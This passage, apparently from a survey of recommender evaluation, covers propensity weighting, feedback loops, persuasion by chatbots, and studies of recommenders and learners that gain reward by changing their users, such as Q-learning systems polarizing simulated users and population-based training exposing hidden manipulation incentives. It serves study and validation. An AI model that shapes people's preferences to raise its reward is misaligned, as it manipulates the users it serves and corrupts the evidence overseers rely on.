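The sum runs over all n impressions. For each one, r is 1 if user u clicked item i and 0 otherwise, b is the chance that the old feed would show the item to that user, and π is the chance that the new feed would. For a feed that shows only reports, π is 1 for reports and 0 for clips, so R is 500/1,000, or 0.5. The estimate is right on average because an item with a small b rarely appears in the log but counts for proportionally more when it does.

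In this log, a validator could have skipped the weights and compared click rates, which are 50 percent for reports and 40 percent for clips. This fails when the feed treats users differently. Suppose the totals for reports and clips stay the same, but half the impressions go to keen readers, and the feed shows reports to them four times as often as to everyone else.

| | Impressions | Clicks | Chance of exposure | Clicks divided by chance |
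|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports shown to readers | 80 | 48 | 0.16 | 300 |
| Reports shown to others | 20 | 2 | 0.04 | 50 |
| Clips shown to readers | 420 | 168 | 0.84 | 200 |
| Clips shown to others | 480 | 192 | 0.96 | 200 |

Reports now get 350 and clips 400, so clips are slightly ahead across all users. Reports had a high click rate because the feed showed them mostly to people who like them. The method's main weakness is that a few clicks can change the result. The estimate of the other users' interest in reports rests on 20 impressions, and each click counts 25 times, so one more click would have raised the total for reports from 350 to 375.

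### Missing features and unknown chances

An analyst with no record of who the keen readers were would get the first answer, 500 to 400, and have no reason to doubt it. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that ordinary engineering often causes this mistake. A company can in principle avoid it because it knows everything its recommender used, but engineers drop features to save costs, or separate teams build models with different features. Leaving out a feature does no harm if it never affected what the system showed. If the feature affected both what the system showed and what people clicked, a model trained without it will misjudge which items work.

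Merkov and colleagues simulate a team that adds such a feature for one day and then removes it. The next model trains on the log from that day and recommends the wrong items to some users, so clicks fall. The system recovers a day later because each model trains only on the previous day's log. But if the team runs an A/B test of versions with and without the feature, and trains both on a shared log, the version without it keeps performing worse for as long as the test lasts, so the test exaggerates the feature's value. Giving each version its own log solves the problem but leaves each with less data.

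These chances are often unknown. Public data sets rarely record them, so Jadidinejad and colleagues had to estimate them from each item's popularity and assume that they were the same for every user. With these estimates, any improvement from inverse propensity weighting over the usual test in ranking the 104 models was small enough to be noise. This is a poor result for estimated chances, but we can't infer from it how well the method works with recorded ones.

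According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), Netflix sends a small share of traffic to a system that picks at random among the candidate assets for a member, with known odds. The system logs those odds for every impression, so the company doesn't have to guess them later. Netflix uses the odds to weight the results, then compares new models with the current one before running an A/B test. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set such odds to minimize error in later estimates. The company must also keep the random picks from harming the service, and may not yet know which models it will want to evaluate.

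A feed that always shows its top-ranked items gives every other item zero chance of appearing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that methods that rely on randomness then become severely biased. Said, Pera and Ekstrand, in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, consider this the core of the problem, since no reweighting can reveal whether someone would have liked an item they never had a chance to see. Randomizing what the feed shows fixes this only for the items included in the randomization. Said and colleagues think asking users or experts about other items is promising but hard to do on a large scale. They also find that standard practice has changed little despite years of criticism.

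### Correcting a system that keeps retraining

A recommender that retrains regularly changes its propensities, the chances that it recommends each item, because what it shows in one round depends on what people did in earlier ones. Krauth, Wang and Jordan designed *causal adjustment for feedback loops* (CAFL) for this situation. They reason that past ratings influence the next recommendations only through the system's current estimate of people's preferences. The system uses that estimate to set the chance of each recommendation, so it can record the chance at the time. When it retrains, it gives more weight to ratings of items it was unlikely to recommend. The aim is to learn how people would respond if someone outside the loop set the recommendations.

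Many recommenders never suggest the same item to a person twice. After the first time, its chance is zero, and ordinary weighting breaks down. CAFL fills the gap with ratings from other rounds. In the simplest case, the system recommends one new pairing of a user and an item per round. After t rounds, the rating from round s gets the weight

W = N/(N − s) · [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) · 1/p],

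where N is the number of possible pairings and p is the chance the system gave that recommendation at the time. Suppose there are ten pairings and five rounds have passed. If the first recommendation had a chance of 1/10, as in a fair lottery, its weight is 10. If the system favored it and gave it a chance of 1/2, the weight is only about 5.6. After nine rounds, the second weight is 9.1, because the record is nearly complete and little correction is needed.

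Krauth and colleagues prove that the method is right on average under three further assumptions. Each pairing must have some chance of being recommended in at least one round. Recommending one item must not affect the ratings of others in the same round, which is doubtful when a report and a clip compete on the same screen. And people must respond to a given recommendation in the same way at all times, because otherwise ratings from one round couldn't be used in place of those from another.

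CAFL's evaluation used only simulations. On a benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, its average squared error on randomly chosen items was 1.818, compared with 2.001 without correction and 1.896 for the best earlier method. It also beat the uncorrected system in two other simulations, though a model that could learn from random items usually did better. CAFL made recommendations less alike across users in one of these simulations but more alike in the one based on Chaney and colleagues' design. Chaney and colleagues had briefly tried weighting with repeated training and found it could make users less alike and raise their utility. A validator therefore shouldn't use falling similarity as a sign that a correction works.

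Another approach is to keep in the data some choices that people made without the system. *EchoTrace* (2026) simulated recommenders built on large language models and retrained them repeatedly. When all the new data followed the system's recommendations, the recommenders generally performed worse over time. When half of the new data came from real users' choices, one recommender's recall, the share of relevant items it found, rose by about 24 percent between the first and fifth rounds on MovieLens data. The measured biases weakened but did not disappear.

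### Where correction stops

All these methods show how people respond to what they see, but that response may have changed. In the simple lottery, the chance of seeing a report is 10 percent. After months of mostly clips, users might click on only 20 percent of the reports they see and 60 percent of the clips.

| | Impressions | Clicks | Clicks divided by chance | Same figure before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
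| Reports | 100 | 20 | 200 | 500 |
| Clips | 900 | 540 | 600 | 400 |

The weighted figures are correct, because these users would click on three times as many clips as reports if the feed showed both equally often. But someone who had only the new log couldn't tell these users apart from people who had always preferred clips. A larger sample or a perfectly recorded lottery would only make the estimate of the new preferences more precise.

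Most work on correcting feedback loops deals with the simpler problem of biased data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, keeps the methods it covers comparable by concentrating on loops that bias a system's training and test data, not on those in which users' preferences change.

CAFL assumes that users' responses stay constant, which rules out such a change. If half of a pooled log came from before the change and half from after it, the weighted totals would be 350 for reports and 500 for clips, which wouldn't describe the users at either time. Krauth and colleagues suggest that a model with time-varying preferences could replace the fixed one. It might show that people had moved from reports to clips, but not whether the feed had caused the shift or they would have changed without it.

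## Finding out whether people themselves have changed

The users in the last example now prefer clips, so their *preference state* (the preferences a person has at a given time) has changed. Showing whether the feed changed it requires a no-system baseline, such as data on similar people who never had the feed. How long the difference from the baseline lasts also matters, because if it disappears once people leave the feed, the feed may have affected only what they did while using it.

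### Ratings that follow the prediction

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films. The new ratings closely matched the old ones when the site showed no prediction, but moved toward the prediction when it showed one, whether or not it was accurate. People could still detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

These participants were rating from memory, so they may have relied on the displayed number when their recollection was vague. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, removed most of that uncertainty by having people watch a television show during the session and rate it right afterward. The ratings still followed the prediction. Poor memory alone therefore can't explain why ratings shifted by an average of 0.35 stars for each star of change in the displayed prediction.

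The format of the display affects the size of the bias. Adomavicius and colleagues' 2022 review describes a later experiment with seven display designs. None removed the bias, but graphics produced less of it than numbers did when people answered on a numerical scale. The item is the same whichever display people see, so this part of the effect probably arises when they pick an answer, not when they watch or listen. That can't explain the whole effect, because a star rating also changed the price in cents that people offered for a song.

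To find out whether the prediction changed anyone's taste, researchers would have to ask people again later without showing them the prediction. The review found little research of this kind and proposed testing delays of between a day and a month. Without such tests, the anchoring experiments are good evidence that systems distort what people report, but weak evidence that they change what people like.

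### Opinions changed by language models

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots have followed people for longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically took 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Some talked with an AI instructed to persuade them, and others with a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the estimates exclude any effect of simply chatting or of answering twice.

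In September 2026, the researchers asked these participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So the AI changed some opinions for months, but about 85 percent of the change wore off.

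The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser who had raised money professionally. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence relative to the comparison group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was detectable. A reward inferred from the first donation would have greatly overstated how much these people would care about giving a few months later.

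An earlier and larger study also found that effects partly last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. One month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so their percentages can't be combined to show how quickly the effects fade.

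It's harder to say what changed in these people. The AI in the 2026 study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across conditions, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. This suggests that the AI mainly changed people's beliefs about the facts, so someone who came to support a policy may still want the same things as before.

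That explanation is plausible but not proven. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a type of conversation identifies the effect of that assignment, which may differ from the effect of the feature the researcher meant to study. Short, slow messages contain fewer claims, but they also change how the conversation feels.

Opinions and actions can also change independently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions, while a comparison group discussed neutral topics such as recycling. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite this work as showing that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information do less to produce action. A validator therefore can't treat a signature as proof of a changed opinion,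 or assume that someone whose actions stayed the same still holds the same opinions.

All these chatbots had instructions to persuade, and most participants talked with one only once or a few times. Daily use of an assistant might renew the effect before it fades, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave that to future research. For more ordinary conversations, *DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigns people to discuss policy with one of six models or to a control condition. It then tests whether their views move in the same direction as those of people in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss the issues with one another. That comparison helps to judge whether an influence is healthy, but even a healthy influence changes the evidence about what people value.

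### The lock-in hypothesis

If chatbots change people's opinions and then learn from those same people, errors could build up. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop can make a whole population converge on false beliefs that are hard to correct.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each gets a new noisy measurement every round. The AI combines the beliefs people report and tells everyone the result. People treat this result as independent evidence although it contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same measurements twice.

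Suppose there are 100 people and each reports one unit of confidence. If the AI gives each report a weight of λ₁, it gains 100λ₁ units from them. If people give the AI's answer a weight of λ₂, each of them then gains 100λ₁λ₂ units. In general, one trip around the loop multiplies confidence by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

When this factor is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so early errors soon outweigh anything people could learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's belief converges to the truth if and only if the factor is at most 1. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 push the factor above 1, and weights of 0.2 raise it to 4. This probably overstates how easily lock-in happens, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger crowd.

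At the point of lock-in, the AI and its users agree almost perfectly, so the AI would do very well in a behavioral validation. But the model of lock-in covers questions of fact, which have right answers, and not changes in what people want.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. In their simulation, 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an expert that secretly drew its views from the group. After 200 rounds of consulting the expert, the simulated people had converged near one end of the opinion scale on each of four topics. But they had been told how far to trust the expert, and they had no new evidence from the world to correct it. The result shows how lock-in could happen, but it doesn't measure how readily real people would defer.

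The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They focused mainly on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

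For these concepts, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked at the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions had learned from recent users and were repeating the same ideas back to them, the trend should bend downward at each switch, and on the main measure it did. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend is some evidence that the new version caused it.

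The evidence is only partial, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody assigned the model versions at random, and the researchers don't know why diversity dropped. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for time, language and other differences, all six measures of diversity fell with version updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not. A new version may also be better at certain tasks, and a lasting change in what people use it for could produce the same bend. Most importantly for a validator, the data record only what people typed, and someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may hold the same beliefs and discuss them elsewhere.

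### Three ways preferences might move

Predicting what a real change in preferences would look like requires a theory of how preferences change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three effects from psychology into equations. Let π be a person's current preference, on a scale from −1 (a pure taste for reports) to +1 (a pure taste for clips). Let v be the item the feed shows, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the speed of change.

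*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Each item moves the person a fixed fraction of the way toward it:

new π = π + γ(v − π).

If someone starts at −0.2 and γ is 0.1, one clip moves her to −0.08 and a second moves her to 0.03, so she leans slightly toward clips. After ten clips she is at 0.58, whether or not she enjoyed them.

In *operant conditioning*, enjoyment does matter, because people repeat what rewards them. Curmei and colleagues model this by comparing a person's rating of each item with the average of their past ratings, weighted toward recent ones. When someone rates a clip above or below that average, their preference for clips rises or falls in proportion to the difference.

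*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of satisfaction to return to its usual level. The person drifts back toward a fixed baseline B at the same rate whatever the feed shows:

new π = π + γ(B − π).

If her baseline is −0.2, ten steps of adaptation bring her from 0.58 back to 0.07.

| Mechanism | During a long run of clips | After the clips stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Taste for clips rises steadily | The new taste stays |
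| Operant conditioning | Taste rises while clips beat expectations, then collapses when expectations catch up | The taste stays wherever the last swing left it |
| Hedonic adaptation | Taste returns to the baseline | Taste continues toward the baseline |

The last column follows from the equations when nothing replaces the clips. When Curmei and colleagues simulated recommenders that adapt to the user, mere exposure produced fairly constant ratings even as the content changed, while operant conditioning made ratings swing up and down. A validator could look for these patterns in a log, but the researchers didn't test them on data from a real recommender. They also know of no psychological evidence for the swings and suggest that their equation for operant conditioning may be wrong.

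The laboratory evidence behind the equations mostly covers short periods. In one experiment, each additional viewing of a product's shape raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. These results are evidence that both mere exposure and adaptation occur, but we can't infer from them which would dominate after a year on a feed.

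The simulations also suggest caution about treating diversity as a sign that people haven't changed. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that keeps pushing a user's taste in the direction it last moved. With mere exposure, it produced more varied viewing and higher ratings than a standard recommender because it kept changing the user. The WildChat study treats falling diversity as a sign of influence, but influence can also make diversity rise.

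### Preference amplification

A feed might also strengthen the tastes people already have. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, prove that this happens in a model of a recommender based on matrix factorization. The system gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The actual probability is

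σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²).

Here γ is the user's sensitivity to influence, between 0 and 1, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. For positive scores, α is 1 − σ(s). Under r, people lean further in the direction the system already predicts, and strong opinions shift less.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a clip has a score of 0.5. The system predicts a 62 percent chance that the user will like it, but the actual chance is 79 percent. The system learns from her response and raises the score. By the time the score reaches 1, the system predicts 73 percent, but the actual chance has risen to 85 percent. The score keeps rising because her taste for the clip remains stronger than the system estimates.

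Kalimeris and colleagues prove that as long as the items differ along every dimension of taste in the model, the estimated preferences grow stronger at every step. The estimates stay constant only for a user with no tastes at all, and even then the slightest disturbance moves them away from that state. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero, so the system predicts the user's likes and dislikes with increasing confidence. In simulations that started from film and music ratings, the predicted probabilities moved toward 0 and 1.

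This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed drift. The proof assumes that the user's real taste responds directly to the system's estimate of it. Curmei and colleagues object that this may get the causation wrong, since people respond to what they see and not to a hidden score. If people instead tired of whatever the system thought they liked, γ would be negative, and with small enough updates the same equations would make the estimated preferences shrink toward zero. The proof also assumes that the features of each item never change.

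The paper includes an experiment on Facebook with two groups of about 37,000 users who had been seeing a lot of videos with borderline nudity. For three weeks, the recommender cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for one group. That group saw fewer of them and interacted with content up to 2 percent more overall. This suggests the demotion improved the service, but the experiment doesn't test the theory, because the researchers measured only viewing and engagement.

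### How little long-term evidence exists

Researchers know very little about whether using a recommender or assistant for months or years changes what people want. Simulations often predict that tastes will become extreme, but Curmei and colleagues note that audits of real systems have not found polarization as strong as the simulations predict. Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews of echo chambers, in which people mostly see views like their own, have reached no definite conclusion.

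The Netflix experiment on recommender improvements measured only viewing, and the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues lasted only four weeks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up after as long as ten months, but the conversations they studied lasted only minutes. None of these studies tracked people's preferences through a year or more of regular use and compared them with the preferences of people who didn't have the system. This lack of evidence doesn't show that changes in preferences are rare, because few studies could have detected them.

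### Rival explanations of a changed choice

Without that evidence, a validator who sees people choosing differently has to consider other causes. The table's example is people choosing more clips than before.

| Explanation | What happened | Observation that separates it from a preference shift |
|---|---|---|
| Changed supply | The feed offers fewer reports, or the reports got worse | The change disappears when people choose from the same fixed menu as before |
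| Habit | People open the top clip automatically | The change disappears on an unfamiliar screen where they must stop and choose |
| Fatigue | People are too tired to read after a long session | The change disappears after a rest |
| Ordinary drift | Tastes changed for reasons unrelated to the feed | Similar people without the feed changed just as much |
| Learning about options | People discovered that clips suit the tastes they already had | People without the feed make the same change after briefly sampling both |

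These explanations can all be partly true. Suppose clips made up 40 percent of users' choices before the feed and 90 percent after months of using it. The validator then offers the same users a fixed menu with equal numbers of clips and reports, and the share of clips chosen falls to 75 percent. When the users choose again after two weeks away from the app, on an unfamiliar screen, it falls to 65 percent. Meanwhile, similar people who never had the feed have gone from 40 to 45 percent on the same menu.

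Of the 50-point rise, 15 points disappeared with the fixed menu, so they probably came from what the feed offered. Another 10 disappeared with a break and a new screen, which fits habit, fatigue or a brief effect of the feed. Ordinary drift explains 5 more. The remaining 20 could be a preference shift or learning. The exact split depends on the order of the tests, because these causes can reinforce one another. For example, clips might be more habit-forming when the feed offers little else.

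Learning is the hardest of these to rule out, because it also lasts and appears only in people who used the feed. The validator could give the comparison group a few varied clips and reports to try. If their share of clips also rose to 65 percent, the feed probably only taught its users what was available. If it stayed at 45 percent and the feed's users had needed months of repetition to change, mere exposure would be a better explanation. But a short sample can't teach everything, because some people learn to enjoy long reports only after reading many of them. By then it is hard to say whether they already had the taste or acquired it by reading.

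## Checking whether training rewards a system for changing people

Suppose a validator has ruled out other explanations and concluded that the feed gave people a taste for clips. The change may be a side effect that didn't affect the system's score in training, or training may reward it because people who like clips click more often or are easier to predict. Even if training rewards the change, the system may not have found the recommendations that earn this reward, so the validator also has to find out whether it has learned to influence people.

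Influence that is only a side effect can spoil the data, but it doesn't inherently tend to make the model look good. If training rewards influence, a system that doesn't influence people today may start after an upgrade, because a better learning method is more likely to find whatever raises the score. If the system has already learned to influence people, its logs contain behavior that it steered toward a high score, so testing its model on those logs is circular.

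*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines useful terms for this check. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learning method if the method, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a recommender scored on accuracy would do better if its least predictable users left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. If the recommender never sees how its choices affect who comes back, it cannot learn to do this, and the incentive stays hidden. Training many recommenders and keeping the most accurate ones may reveal it.

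A validator can't rule out an incentive just by watching what a system does. The system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive by chance or because its training was too short.

### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and a fixed reward function. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* has five parts:

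M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of situations, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person may be in. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* leads to a new situation s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person in state θ places on that step.

A cognitive state is broader than a preference state, because it includes beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how someone evaluates what happens. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader term because methods that infer rewards can't reliably separate these things. For example, such a method might infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player wants to lose.

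In an ordinary MDP, each step has one value. Here it can have several, since a person may judge the same recommendation differently before and after months on a feed. Someone therefore has to decide whose judgment counts. A recommender trained on clicks settles this without anyone discussing it, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Over H steps, such a system in effect maximizes

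R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ(H−1)(step H−1),

where θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the person's successive states. Carroll and colleagues call this sum the *real-time reward*, and it is one of eight objectives they compare. The number of steps, H, is the *horizon*.

The paper defines influence against a no-system baseline, which is how a person's cognitive state would develop under a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences θ₀, θ₁, …, θ(H−1) from that baseline. An objective has an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. If even one of the best policies does not, the objective has no influence incentive.

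The definition covers both good and bad influence, and it deliberately includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy then makes completely random recommendations, which may still change people. This counts as an influence incentive even though changing people adds nothing to the score. To distinguish this case from one where influence raises the score, a validator can check whether the same recommendations would score as well if people's preferences stayed fixed.

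### How influence can pay for itself

The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories illustrates a rewarded change. At each step, the system either shows Bob conspiracy content or does nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
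| Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the system always does nothing, the real-time reward over H steps is 10H. If it always shows the content, the reward is −100 for the first step, which Bob objects to, and 100 for each of the remaining H − 1 steps, which he values. The total is 100H − 200. Influence earns 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten, while inaction earns 20, 30 and 100. Influence yields more reward than inaction at any horizon longer than two steps because Bob objects only once and approves at every later step.

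Carroll and colleagues argue that even if these numbers are right, concluding that influence leaves Bob better off overall assumes we can add value up over time and measure both versions of Bob on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Letting the original Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer doesn't help, because the later Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and the escalation would never end.

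The sum can also favor influence that neither version of a person prefers. In another of their examples, a person values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence, those values rise to 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, but over ten steps constant influence earns 180 and leaving the person alone earns 50, because the influence makes the person value both options more highly. A company that judges a product by its average rating has the same problem if using the product makes people more generous raters.

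Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons create influence incentives in a class of cases where the number of situations and actions is finite and every action has a certain outcome. The person starts in one of two possible cognitive states, and a particular action, available in a situation the system can reach, permanently moves them into the other. If some policy yields more real-time reward per step, on average over the long run, than any policy that never makes this change, then the real-time reward has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

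The proof works because changing the person lowers the score by a limited amount, while the benefit keeps growing. If the change loses 50 points and then brings in 2 extra points per step, the gains make up for the loss after 25 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar. Real people also change back, and they have many more than two states, so the theorem doesn't prove that every system with a long horizon has an incentive to change people. It does give a reason to check whether people who have changed add more to the system's score than people who haven't.

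### Why a short horizon does not remove the problem

Bob would be safe from a system with a horizon of one or two steps. Some researchers have therefore recommended *myopic* systems, which consider only the immediate reward. But some kinds of influence increase the immediate reward.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which earns more than news today but disillusions readers and lowers what the site earns from them later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader values news at 6 and clickbait at 8. After her first piece of clickbait, she values anything the site shows her at only 2. A myopic system picks clickbait because 8 is more than 6. Over ten steps, though, constant clickbait totals 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, while constant news totals 60. The best ten-step plan is to serve news nine times and then clickbait, for a total of 62. A system that makes a new ten-step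 plan after every recommendation never reaches that last step, so it keeps serving news.

Here a longer horizon reduces harmful influence, which Carroll and colleagues say was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward other kinds of influence. A system that plans over months could learn that making people addicted increases its reward, which a system that looks only one step ahead cannot learn.

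Influence that earns more than inaction at one horizon can earn less at a longer one. In one constructed case, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero, as if a novelty were wearing off. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and inaction 5. Over six steps, influence is ahead by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to a horizon of 15. At 16 steps, inaction is ahead again by 16 to 15. A validator who tested this system only at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive for influence and would miss the one that exists from 6 to 15 steps.

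### Experiments with hidden incentives

The mathematics shows when an incentive is present, but not whether a learning method will exploit it. Krueger and colleagues studied this experimentally. They call a change in a system's input data *auto-induced distributional shift* if the system's own behavior caused it. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by changing its users so they are easier to predict. The researchers tested which learning methods change users when the designers intend only better prediction.

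"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two very simple "unit tests" in which a method that finds the hidden incentive will almost certainly act on it. In one, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number and removes all the error on the second. This trick lowers total error over time if the second number's usual variance is above 0.25, and a program that uses it fails the test.

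The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current step's reward by half a point and raises the next step's by a full point. A program that maximizes only its immediate reward should defect, and defecting passes the test. Cooperating is like giving up some reward today to change a user in a way that brings in more reward tomorrow.

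Ordinary learning methods almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the training program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the settings that control how each one learns. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests. The score they were supposed to maximize hadn't changed, but the selection step compared learners after their earlier actions had taken effect, so it favored those that had accepted a lower score earlier in exchange for a higher one later.

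Failures also occurred when selection took place after every step, so a longer view can't be the only cause. The other likely cause is a misleading correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it receives the higher reward that follows cooperation. In another experiment, Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore all future rewards and there was no selection step.

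The table shows how this can happen. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous move gets results mainly from the top-left and bottom-right cells, where defecting earns −0.5 and cooperating earns 0. A recommender could make the same mistake if it always serves clips to people it has already taught to like them. Clips would then look like a better choice than they were when those people started.

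Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment in a copy benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of the ordinary methods. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached 20 percent.

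The remedy didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. Showing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matching trials without it. They used groups of 20 recommenders, selected every ten steps for how accurately they predicted clicks.

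Selection made the recommenders more accurate and helped them reach a given accuracy sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Above 60 percent accuracy, recommenders trained with selection had changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, but at low accuracies they had changed users less. This matters for behavioral validation because the recommenders were selected for predictive accuracy, which is also what a validator looks for in an inferred reward.

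### Learning to polarize simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, objected that these experiments used learning methods unlike those in current recommender research. Many newer recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when such a recommender influences its users' opinions to increase later engagement.

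They separate the opportunity for tampering from its use. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect a user's interests and would get more reward by doing so. The system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations couldn't change interests. The system can learn to do this without a model of the user's mind, just by finding that certain recommendations are followed by more clicks later.

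Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and a recommender that chose 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking either of the others. The centrist started with a 40 percent chance for centrist articles and 20 percent for either of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made left- and right-leaning users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because, unlike the versions used in industry, it provably approaches the best policy.

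The recommender learned to influence every user except the centrist. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-leaning users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing articles, even though they rarely clicked these. It then returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Suppose seven right-wing articles are enough to bring the strong-left user up to the 75 percent limit. Showing them instead of left-wing articles loses 7 × 0.3, or about 2 clicks. If the last 15 articles are all left-wing, the user then clicks 15 × 0.35, or about 5 more of them than they would have without the change. Someone who examined only the last part of the session would see that the recommender predicts its user well, but would see no sign that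 it had strengthened the preference it was predicting.

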